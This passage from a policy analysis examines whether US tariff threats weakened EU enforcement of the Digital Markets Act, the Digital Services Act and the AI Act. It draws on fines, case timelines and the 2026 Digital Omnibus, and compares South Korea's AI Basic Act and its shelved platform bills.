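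The specific digital promises were narrower. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, charges that telecoms companies would collect from heavy users of their networks such as Netflix and YouTube. Both sides also agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement did not mention the DMA or the DSA by name, and it set no procedure for deciding which barriers were unjustified.

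It also left steel and aluminium unsettled. Most European goods got an all-inclusive tariff ceiling of 15%, but the two metals stayed at 50% while the two sides discussed quotas that might let some in at a lower rate. This probably did more to keep the platform laws under pressure than the sentence on digital barriers, because Washington could offer to cut the 50% tariff without reopening the rest of the deal.

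Four days after the statement, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that kept digital taxes or rules aimed at American companies. The EU replied that it had a "sovereign right" to regulate companies on its territory, according to Courthouse News' *EU defies Trump's digital tax ultimatum, rattling a fragile trade deal* (2025). The deal's wording therefore gave the EU almost no protection against a new demand.

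European governments had to weigh US involvement in Ukraine as well as tariffs. Commission officials argued at the time that the deal's drawbacks were worth accepting to keep Washington engaged on Ukraine, Euronews reported in December 2025, though by then the deal had not given Europe a larger role in the peace negotiations. A concession on the platform laws could have the same motive, and a study of tariffs alone would miss it.

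### From the steel offer to the DMA talks

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called Lutnick's steel offer of November 2025 blackmail. The Commission continued its enforcement in the following weeks. It began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival AI providers out of WhatsApp, and on 5 December it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million in its first penalty under the DSA. Four days later, Ara's *Open war between the US and the EU over Big Tech* (2025) judged that the EU had yielded to Washington on trade and military matters but stood firm on digital rules. Daily Sabah's *Big Tech, EU rules* reported the more cautious view of Rupprecht Podszun, a competition law professor in Düsseldorf, that supporters of enforcement had the upper hand for now but the real test was still to come.

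USTR named nine companies in its threat on 16 December: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral AI, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. ITIF added three more and found that the eleven with public accounts earned over $129 billion a year in the United States, though some of the figures cover all of North America or the Americas. Publicis, a French advertising group, makes 56% of its sales in the United States. These firms mostly sell services, so a ceiling on tariffs does not help them.

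A week later the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and the others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress American views. A visa ban could influence enforcement more directly than a tariff does, because it affects the officials and researchers who build a DSA case instead of costing steelmakers money. A junior official may hesitate to sign the next case as a result. The bans are not trade linkage, however, because no trade benefit depends on them.

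In April 2026 Greer said that the United States was discussing the DMA with the Commission, "really for the first time ever". Ribera had refused to treat the law as a "bargaining chip". Commission officials could defend the talks as an explanation of the rules, which regulators do give foreign governments. But they had previously resisted even that, so Washington had reason to count the talks as progress.

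The EU was meanwhile conceding on tariffs. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted on cutting EU duties on American industrial goods, after Trump had threatened "much higher" tariffs if the cuts were not in place by 4 July, according to Reuters' *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026). The EU made these concessions in return for trade concessions from the US, and they required no change to its platform laws.

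### The Google fine and the missing investigation

The Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July 2026 for two practices, according to Feng. Google had displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently in search results than those of other companies. It had also restricted app developers from telling users they could pay less outside its Play store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to change both practices or face further fines.

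Greer said the decision created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026). The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, citing billions of dollars of fines on Google, Apple and other American companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He promised to start at once and said he expected to impose high tariffs soon.

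USTR does not appear to have opened that investigation by early December 2026. On 27 November, *'Tide is turning'* (Chapman, 2026) relayed a Politico report that listed an inquiry into "digital discrimination" among those still to come. A year earlier, when USTR made its threat in December 2025, Bloomberg News' *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* had already described a Section 301 case as in preparation.

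Opening a case leaves an obvious public record. When USTR began its cases on manufacturing overcapacity in March, it opened a docket for comments and set a hearing date (USTR, 2026). No such record seems to exist for the platform laws. If USTR opened a technology case in mid-December and moved as fast as it did on forced labour, tariffs could follow in late April 2027.

USTR may be waiting because it has had two large cases to run, and those do more to replace the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. It may also see the wait as useful. Jennifer Thornton, USTR's general counsel, has said that the aim of Section 301 cases is "not revenue generation but really leverage", and Washington can get leverage from an investigation by offering not to start it. But each month without an investigation also gives the Commission a reason to lower its estimate of p, the chance that Washington carries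 out a threat.

The October 2026 message on steel came about three weeks after Google's 60 days had run out. The Commission could then impose further fines if Google had not complied, so Washington was asking for restraint when the Commission could have easily granted it without attracting much notice. The Commission declined to comment on the message, according to the Politico report that Penfrat quoted.

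The tariff threat of 25 November had a different legal ground. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that USTR objected to excess manufacturing capacity and named cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals as the sectors most affected. USTR will take comments until 5 January 2027 and hold a hearing on 25 January. NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it expected any new duty to respect the 15% ceiling "in full, including when combined with existing duties".

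As drafted, the proposal seems to keep European exporters roughly where the Turnberry deal had put them, because USTR would subtract the EU's normal tariff and any existing Section 301 duty from the 15%. It would add much less pressure on the DMA than a new tariff on top of existing duties. Steel still gives the US more leverage, because duties on steel and aluminium reach 50%, as Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) noted on 1 December.

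European governments also seem less worried than they were. Diplomats and lawmakers told Politico that many countries were more prepared for a clash after the Republicans lost the midterm elections, and that EU leaders were openly discussing a new levy on large digital companies. "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one diplomat asked. In the earlier inequality, this diplomat would put s, the chance that the tariff returns even after a concession, close to one.

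### The record of fines

The main fines since Trump returned to office are these.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500m | Stopped developers from pointing users to offers outside its app store |
| 23 April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200m | Made users accept tracking across its services or pay a subscription |
| 5 September 2025 | Google | Ordinary competition law | €2,950m | Favoured its own advertising technology |
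| 5 December 2025 | X | DSA | €120m | Misleading "verified" badges; poor access to advertising and research data |
| 23 July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890m | Favoured its own services in search; restricted developers in its app store |

Steptoe puts DMA fines in 2025 at €3.65 billion, compared with €700 million in the table. The difference equals the September fine on Google, which was a competition case, so Steptoe probably counted it as a DMA fine by mistake. Much of the American criticism contains the same confusion. ITIF's total of over €11 billion in European fines on Google comes from four competition cases, and repealing the DMA would not have prevented any of them.

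The EU has not changed the text of the laws in response to tariff pressure. The thresholds, duties and maximum fines that ITIF described in June 2026 are the ones the EU adopted in 2022, and the EU does not seem to have passed any amendment weakening the DSA either. It is harder to tell whether enforcement has changed, and the best evidence is how long the cases took and how large the fines were.

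The Commission opened its first DMA investigations, into Apple, Meta and Google, in March 2024. Under the law, it should try to finish within twelve months. It fined Apple and Meta after thirteen months and Google after twenty-eight. Google's case passed the twelve-month target just after Trump's February 2025 memorandum, in which he threatened tariffs over foreign fines on American technology companies, so the timing fits a delay caused by trade pressure. But Google also proposed several changes to its search results while the case was open, and the Commission had to assess them. That could easily have added some months, though fifteen more than Apple's and Meta's cases took is a lot.

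The DMA fines are small as well. Google's 2026 fine was about $1 billion, or about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion. The maximum would have been about $40 billion. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under competition law for favouring its own shopping service in search results, which was about 3% of the company's revenue the year before. The 2026 fine was a smaller share of revenue even though it covered more services and an extra offence.

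Much of this gap has an ordinary explanation. The 2017 fine covered conduct that had lasted up to nine years, while gatekeepers have had duties under the DMA only since March 2024. The Commission also fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, during the tariff dispute, so trade pressure did not keep every fine low. The Commission may also be setting lower DMA fines at first because the law is new. The small DMA fines are therefore, at most, weak evidence that trade pressure affected enforcement.

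### Which concessions were real

The table below applies the four questions to each suspected concession.

| Suspected concession | Did Washington demand a change? | Did a change follow the demand? | Was there a sufficient domestic cause? | Is there a written concession or testimony? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network usage fees, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, in the joint statement |
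| Google advertising fine held back, September 2025 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, for a few days | None evident | Yes, press accounts of Šefčovič's role |
| Small DMA fines, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Possibly, a new law and short infringements | None known |
| Fifteen extra months on the Google DMA case | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Possibly, Google's offers | None known |
| Talks with Washington about the DMA, 2026 | Yes | Yes | None evident | Yes, Greer confirmed them |
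| Softer enforcement after October 2026 | Yes | Too early to tell | Unknown | None known |

The promise on network fees is the clearest written concession, but the EU probably gave up little by making it. Many member governments had opposed the fees before Trump took office, and the EU had never adopted them. Reports of trade deals tend to exaggerate this kind of concession, since both sides gain from presenting the end of an already failing plan as a win for Washington.

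The April 2025 fines show how hard motives are to read. The Commission issued them during a 90-day tariff pause meant for negotiation. EU officials denied that politics had influenced the timing, while the companies thought it had, according to Axios' *Trump's trade war collides with EU's moves on Big Tech* (2025). Critics in Europe could instead conclude that the Commission had kept the fines low to avoid provoking Trump.

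Those who think the laws held can point to the timing of the fines. The Commission fined Google twice, and X, Apple and Meta once each, while Washington was threatening tariffs. It issued the July 2026 fine two days after American lawmakers had asked Trump to open a trade case. ITIF, which wants the DMA changed, complained in June 2026 that the EU showed "no sign of moderating". This is useful evidence because ITIF was looking for signs that the EU was softening, but it was also arguing for retaliation, which gave it a motive to describe the EU as immovable.

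American pressure may even have made it harder to soften the EU's rules. Commission and national officials told CEPA privately that Washington's open attacks on the rules were more likely to hinder than help their own efforts to reduce regulation, because no European leader wants to appear to give way. This reluctance could protect a rule from repeal for some time, but it protects less against a slower investigation, which nobody has to announce.

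A stronger threat might also have achieved more. ITIF points to Section 899, a tax provision in a 2025 US budget bill that would have added a surcharge of 5% to 20% on the American income of people and companies from countries with "unfair" taxes. The House of Representatives had already passed a version when, on 26 June 2025, the other G7 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, agreed to exempt American-owned groups from parts of the global minimum tax. Congress then dropped the surcharge. The change came soon after the demand, the bargain was put in writing, and European governments had no obvious domestic reason to give up the rule. ITIF suggests that Congress could draft a similar bill against the DMA.

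The threats against the platform laws have been vaguer than that. They came from several officials, changed from month to month and never led to a formal finding. The EU has resisted them, but that does not show how the Commission would respond to a specific tariff with a set date.

On this evidence, the text of the laws held, and the Commission has mostly kept punishing breaches. Enforcement did soften in one short delay, and trade worries probably slowed the Google DMA case, though it is unclear by how much. The companies gained from that slowdown even though they eventually paid. Google could keep its search results largely unchanged for more than a year after the law's target date for a decision, and its fine does not restore the visitors that hotel and travel sites lost in the meantime.

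## The EU AI Act under trade pressure

The EU has not changed the text of the DMA or the DSA during the tariff dispute, but it has amended the AI Act. In July 2026 it published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. The United States had by then been objecting to the Act in writing for more than a year, but the details of the package point mostly to causes other than American pressure.

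### High-risk systems and powerful models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models that developers build them on. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses the Act lists, which include hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, keep technical records and design it so that a person can oversee it.

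The strictest duties on models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the tokens (word fragments) in its training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁵. The developer of such a model must:

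- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act sets out these four duties in only a few lines. A code of practice the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 supplies the detail. Developers that sign it agree to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. They also agree to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

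Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties it covers either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The AI Act's duties for model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

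### American objections to the Act

US vice-president JD Vance warned at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that they should not adopt the EU's code of practice for AI models in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025).

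This letter is the most direct documented American demand about an EU AI safety rule, and it seems to have achieved little. The code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out ten weeks late, and the letter may have contributed to the delay. The final version still kept the commitments on testing, security and incident reporting, and most of the large American developers signed it.

The March 2025 draft had already weakened the code in one respect before the letter. It moved some dangers, such as large-scale discrimination, from the list developers had to assess to a list they could consider. Fortune (2025) reported that month that European lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the Commission was watering it down under lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory,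 a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, also blamed the companies.

Lobbying by American companies differs from trade linkage because companies cannot offer tariff cuts. US government support could still have strengthened their lobbying by making them bolder. An EU official involved with the code told Euronews in May 2025 that this had not happened and that American companies were still "very proactive". The official had an interest in saying so, but the signatures on the code that summer support the claim.

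The Act also appears in the National Trade Estimate, USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers. NetChoice (2025), an American technology industry group, welcomed the Act's inclusion in the 2025 edition as a "much-needed shift" from the Biden years. USTR (2026) released the next edition on 31 March 2026. It lists the Act again, along with AI policies in five other jurisdictions, according to St. Louis (2026) in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*. St. Louis, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen and opposes the report, says those additions are mostly efforts to build local AI industries, such as Japanese subsidies. American trade officials therefore seem to worry as much about foreign support for AI as about foreign safety rules.

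A listing has no legal effect, but it can provide material for a Section 301 case. Groups that want a listing also submit cost estimates. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, told USTR that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost, or would probably cost, large American technology firms more than $100 million a year.

US officials have worked harder against other EU laws than against the AI Act. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, said in April 2026 that removing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, would fix "90 percent of issues" in speeding up American and European leadership in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe* (2026). *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules* (Wälde, 2026) reported that in August Washington threatened action under the Turnberry deal over the EU's environmental and human rights rules.

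The administration's general view of AI rules has not softened much abroad. *US pushes looser approach to AI regulation, while EU pushes new law* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that it called for deregulation at a G20 ministerial meeting around the start of September 2026. But none of these statements, as reported, offered a tariff cut in exchange for a particular change to the AI Act, whereas Lutnick's steel offer did seek changes to digital rules in general.

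### The trade case against the Act

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) sets out the fullest version of the American complaint. It was published by ITIF, the think tank that also argued for retaliation over the DMA. It cites a count of 12 developers whose models have probably passed the 10²⁵ threshold, of which seven are American and one is European. Nagrath adds that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, while Chinese ones receive 0.03%, so Chinese developers face almost no comparable burden in Europe.

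The EU can reply that a threshold based on computing power applies regardless of nationality, and Nagrath's own figures support this. Nagrath counts 40 foundation models from the United States (70%), 14 from China and 3 from Europe, while Americans make up 58% of the developers past the threshold. The comparison is rough because models and developers are different units, but it doesn't suggest that the EU chose a threshold that singles out Americans. The AI Act also lacks the DMA's awkward drafting history.

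Nagrath's second complaint is about fines, which can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. That ceiling applies only to banned practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and the limit for breaches of the model duties is 3%. Even a 3% fine can be large relative to AI revenue if a company earns most of its money from other products. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Nagrath puts its AI business at $13 billion a year. A 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion, or 65% of that AI revenue, and a 7% fine would be $19.7 billion.

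Deterrence is a weaker argument for turnover-based fines under the AI Act than under the DMA, because a company that breaks the DMA usually profits from doing so in its main business. Microsoft's office software has little to do with whether it tested a model properly, but revenue from that software would still raise the maximum fine.

Washington may also worry about the Act's influence outside Europe. Nearly half the companies that cite it in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). If Washington fears that European rules will become the world's default, exempting a few American developers would not resolve that concern.

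### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, the member governments followed on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cooley sets out most of the main dates below.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems with a listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
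| High-risk safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

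The 2024 Act already set a 2030 date for high-risk systems that public authorities use, if those systems are on the market before the high-risk duties begin. Cooley also lists this date as a move from 2026, but the Omnibus did not add that delay.

The postponement will have some permanent effects. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling new units of the same type and model. A hiring program launched in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from the start. Systems that public authorities use must still comply by August 2030.

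The Omnibus also narrowed the Act. AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. If it does this properly, the level of protection should be about the same, but loose requirements would weaken it. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

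Parliament and the member governments changed the Commission's proposal. They kept the requirement to register systems that a supplier has itself judged not to be high-risk, but simplified it. They also kept a strict test for using sensitive personal data to look for bias. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the original proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidance were ready, with the dates in the table as a backstop. The final law uses only the backstop dates, which lets companies plan around a fixed date but means the duties can no longer begin earlier.

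The Omnibus did not change the four duties on the most powerful models, the 10²⁵ threshold or the 3% fines. It made one small change to the code of practice. The Commission can no longer use a formal legal act to give a code general validity across the EU, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

Enforcement against large developers became stronger in one way. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, now has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can enter premises in the EU, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers mainly affect the American companies that the US government wants to protect.

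### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

The US government had called the Act a trade barrier and attacked the code, so there was American pressure, although no public American request for this particular delay is known. The timing is also consistent with that pressure having played a part. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman said "There is no stop the clock" (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The Turnberry deal followed later that month, and by November the Commission was proposing a delay.

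However, the domestic causes were strong, and several are older than the tariff dispute. A company can show that it meets the Act by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. They published the first standard only in October 2026, after the high-risk duties would originally have begun. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

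European politicians and companies wanted a delay too. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, complained about the burden of EU technology rules in his September 2024 report on competitiveness, before Trump's re-election. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk stage. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered models. The European Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a simplification programme it had announced in February 2025, two months before Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs.

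Late standards only partly explain the delay. The Act never made compliance depend on them, and the Commission could have issued its own specifications. The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems are high-risk. Paul, Weiss notes that the draft guidelines came out at the same time as the final text of the Omnibus, about five months after the Act's deadline. A government that wants a delay for diplomatic reasons could create an excuse by preparing slowly. No evidence suggests that the Commission did this, and the standards bodies were behind schedule before the Commission had much reason to stall.

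What the Commission chose to delay is better evidence of its motives than the timing. If it had wanted to please Washington, it would most naturally have delayed the model duties, which fall mostly on American developers and are explained in a code that the US mission had complained about. It could also have used the same excuse, a lack of standards, because as of October 2026 it had not requested harmonised standards for models. Yet the model duties went ahead on schedule. The changes to machinery and safety components mainly help manufacturers, many of them European. However, American suppliers of high-risk systems also gain from the delay, so the pattern has exceptions.

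On 20 May 2026, about two weeks after EU negotiators agreed on the Omnibus, USTR said that the EU still needed to address non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the US did not see the Omnibus as a win, since American officials might have accepted the delay and still asked for more.

The one piece of testimony on the other side is a November 2025 Financial Times report, citing a senior EU official, that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration as part of its simplification work. The report does not show that Washington offered anything in return for changes, or that the Commission would otherwise have kept the August 2026 date.

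| Change | Did Washington demand a change? | Did a change follow the demand? | Was there a sufficient domestic cause? | Is there a written concession or testimony? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer mandatory risks in the code, March 2025 | In general terms | Yes, but it came before the April letter | Probably, company lobbying | None known |
| Code published ten weeks late, July 2025 | Yes, in the April letter | Yes | Possibly, disputes over the draft | None known |
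| High-risk duties delayed, 2026 | In general terms | Yes | Yes, late standards and European demands | One press report of talks |
| Machinery moved to its own rules, 2026 | None known | Does not arise | Yes, overlap with machinery law | None known |
| Duties on the most powerful models | Yes, through the letter on the code | No change | Does not arise | None known |

The EU would very probably have delayed the high-risk duties without any American pressure. The chance that it would have kept the original date was, at a reasonable guess, about one in ten. American pressure may have had more effect on the length of the delay, or on how readily governments accepted it, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

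Some critics think the EU conceded too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act overregulation and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave Brussels more time. Her complaint is about European competitiveness, so pressure for the next round of amendments could also come from within the EU.

### How the model duties could still weaken

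The Commission can raise the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object within three months. Developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing, which is a good technical reason to update the threshold. Raising it would also relieve some American developers, and the Commission could describe the change as a routine update. If the Commission raised the threshold after an American demand and didn't publish its technical reasons, it would be hard to tell whether trade pressure had caused the change.

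Softer enforcement would attract even less notice. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will act. The AI Office now has sole authority over many AI systems, which takes cases away from national regulators that might have been bolder. A national regulator can still ask the office to look into such a system, and the office must say within four months whether it will act and why. Members of the public can also complain about a system, but the office does not have to open an investigation.

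Staffing is another weak point. The Omnibus says the AI Office should have adequate resources, but it leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. An office with too few technical experts would open fewer cases, even if nobody in Brussels had decided to treat American companies leniently.

### Washington's own turn towards oversight

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by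 31 January 2027.

This makes it more awkward for USTR to call the EU's model duties unreasonable, because it would have to explain why outside scrutiny is a trade barrier in the EU when the White House also asks for it. But the two kinds of scrutiny only partly overlap. The EU requires a developer to evaluate the model, whereas an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures may never test it.

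The accord could also lead Washington to ask the EU to accept American audits in place of European supervision, an arrangement similar to the meatpacking settlement. That could be a reasonable way to avoid duplicate testing if the audits are strict. If they are not, the EU would be replacing a duty backed by fines with a promise that could be broken without penalty.

Developers have begun asking for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that American law require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training runs. That blocking power goes further than the EU's duties on AI model developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's earlier call in September for a slowdown, but that does not mean they support every part of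 his later plan.

Trade complaints usually start with companies, and a developer that wants mandatory testing at home is less likely to complain about it in Europe. It could still object to the European version, for instance over its fines or paperwork. Companies also do not decide trade policy. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

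EU and US officials may agree more in private than they can in public. Mark Scott, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran transatlantic workshops on digital policy in 2026. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) reports that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety, but that distrust keeps them from cooperating openly. At least one of the workshops, in June, took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids identifying the speakers, so outsiders cannot check how senior or representative they were. Scott's concrete examples of agreement are about social media and app stores, not about testing AI models.

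Scott traces much of the distrust to the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, which made European officials more determined to depend less on the United States. A commissioner who weakened the AI Act's model duties now would appear to be yielding to a government that had threatened a member state's territory. But the same distrust makes it harder for the two sides to agree on shared tests that would remove much of American companies' practical reason to complain.

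## AI rules in South Korea and the United Kingdom during tariff talks

South Korea, like the EU, gave companies extra time under its AI law while bargaining with Washington over tariffs. In the same months it shelved a bill on online platforms, and the head of its competition regulator publicly cited trade as a reason. The same government handled both measures under the same foreign pressure, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that make comparisons between countries unreliable. The United Kingdom is harder to study because the AI bill its government promised in 2024 has never appeared.

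### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Lawmakers say 80% to 90% of the law promotes the AI industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration explains the remaining requirements to American exporters in *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label artificial images, video or sound that people could mistake for real. High-impact AI means systems that can seriously affect someone's life or rights, for example in medical care or lending. Operators of these systems must have a risk management plan, human oversight, written records and a way to explain results.

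Companies have a separate duty to identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if those systems also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. This is the closest equivalent to the EU's rules for the most powerful models. The threshold counts all the operations in the training run, not operations per second, as some accounts describe it. It is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained on the same data would need about ten times as many parameters to cross it as to cross the EU's.

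The highest fine under the Korean law is KRW 30 million, or about $20,000. The EU AI Act's highest fixed fine, for banned practices, is about 2,000 times as large. South Korea's science ministry can also order a company to correct a breach or suspend what it is doing, so the law is somewhat stronger than its fines alone would make it. A suspension would worry a company like OpenAI far more than a $20,000 fine.

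For at least the first year, though, the ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. This exception does little to enforce a duty meant to prevent harm, because a developer that skipped its risk assessment in 2026 would probably not be investigated or fined unless someone had already been badly hurt.

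Min, a privacy lawyer, argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the law was "largely an empty shell". Min was writing after the ministry published its draft rules in September 2025, and expected real oversight to come from data protection law instead. In June 2026, South Korea fined the online retailer Coupang a record KRW 625 billion ($403 million) over a data breach, as Kim (2026) reported in *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*. This supports Min's view, since the fine was more than 20,000 times the maximum under the AI law.

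### The platform bills and the November pledge

President Lee Jae Myung promised two bills on online platforms in his 2025 election campaign, and his party had a majority in parliament. The Monopoly Regulation Act would designate the largest platforms and ban practices such as tying one service to another, much as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. The Fairness Act would protect merchants who sell through platforms by requiring written contracts, advance notice of changes and payment deadlines.

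In November 2025 South Korea and the United States published the terms of a trade deal. South Korea would invest $350 billion in the United States, and the United States would lower its tariff on most South Korean goods to 15%. Both governments also promised that laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies or create "unnecessary barriers" for them. USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade and Investment Deal* lists network usage fees and online platform regulations among these laws. It does not mention AI, although selling access to a model is presumably a digital service.

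This concession is firmer than the EU's promise at Turnberry, which named no platform law. ITIF's *The Korean Government Should Keep Its Word* called its language on platform rules the most specific in any recent American deal, and argued that passing even the Fairness Act would break the commitment. But a Korean official told the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun that the Fairness Act had little to do with trade because it applied to all platforms and did not regulate them heavily.

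Trade talks were already hindering the Monopoly Regulation Act before the pledge. At his September 2025 confirmation hearing to head the Korea Fair Trade Commission, Ju Biung-ghi said the importance of the negotiations made it difficult to push the bill hard. Park (2025), in *Korea-U.S. agreement effectively halts 'the Online Platform Act'*, reported that the government had already put the bill on hold because of American opposition. In November, as head of the commission, Ju said that new platform legislation "would be difficult" while "trade issues are still involved", according to IANS's *US Trade Concerns Delay South Korea's Push For New Laws* (2025).

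Washington objected to the Monopoly Regulation Act, the government then slowed down, and Ju, the official responsible, gave trade as the reason. Few officials say this in public, which makes the Act the best-documented case so far of trade pressure holding up a bill. Ju had some motive to blame Washington, since that is easier than admitting that members of his own party disliked the bill, or that Korean companies did. Korean platforms would also have had duties under it. But the president had campaigned on the policy and had the votes to pass it, so domestic opposition alone is not a convincing explanation for the delay.

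The Fairness Act shows smaller signs of the same pressure. Luck and Gray mention in *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft* that in November 2025 legislators discussed dropping a cap on fees from the bill and the words "Online Platform" from its title. The trade pledge uses those same words, so it probably prompted the proposed title change, though the legislators may have had another reason.

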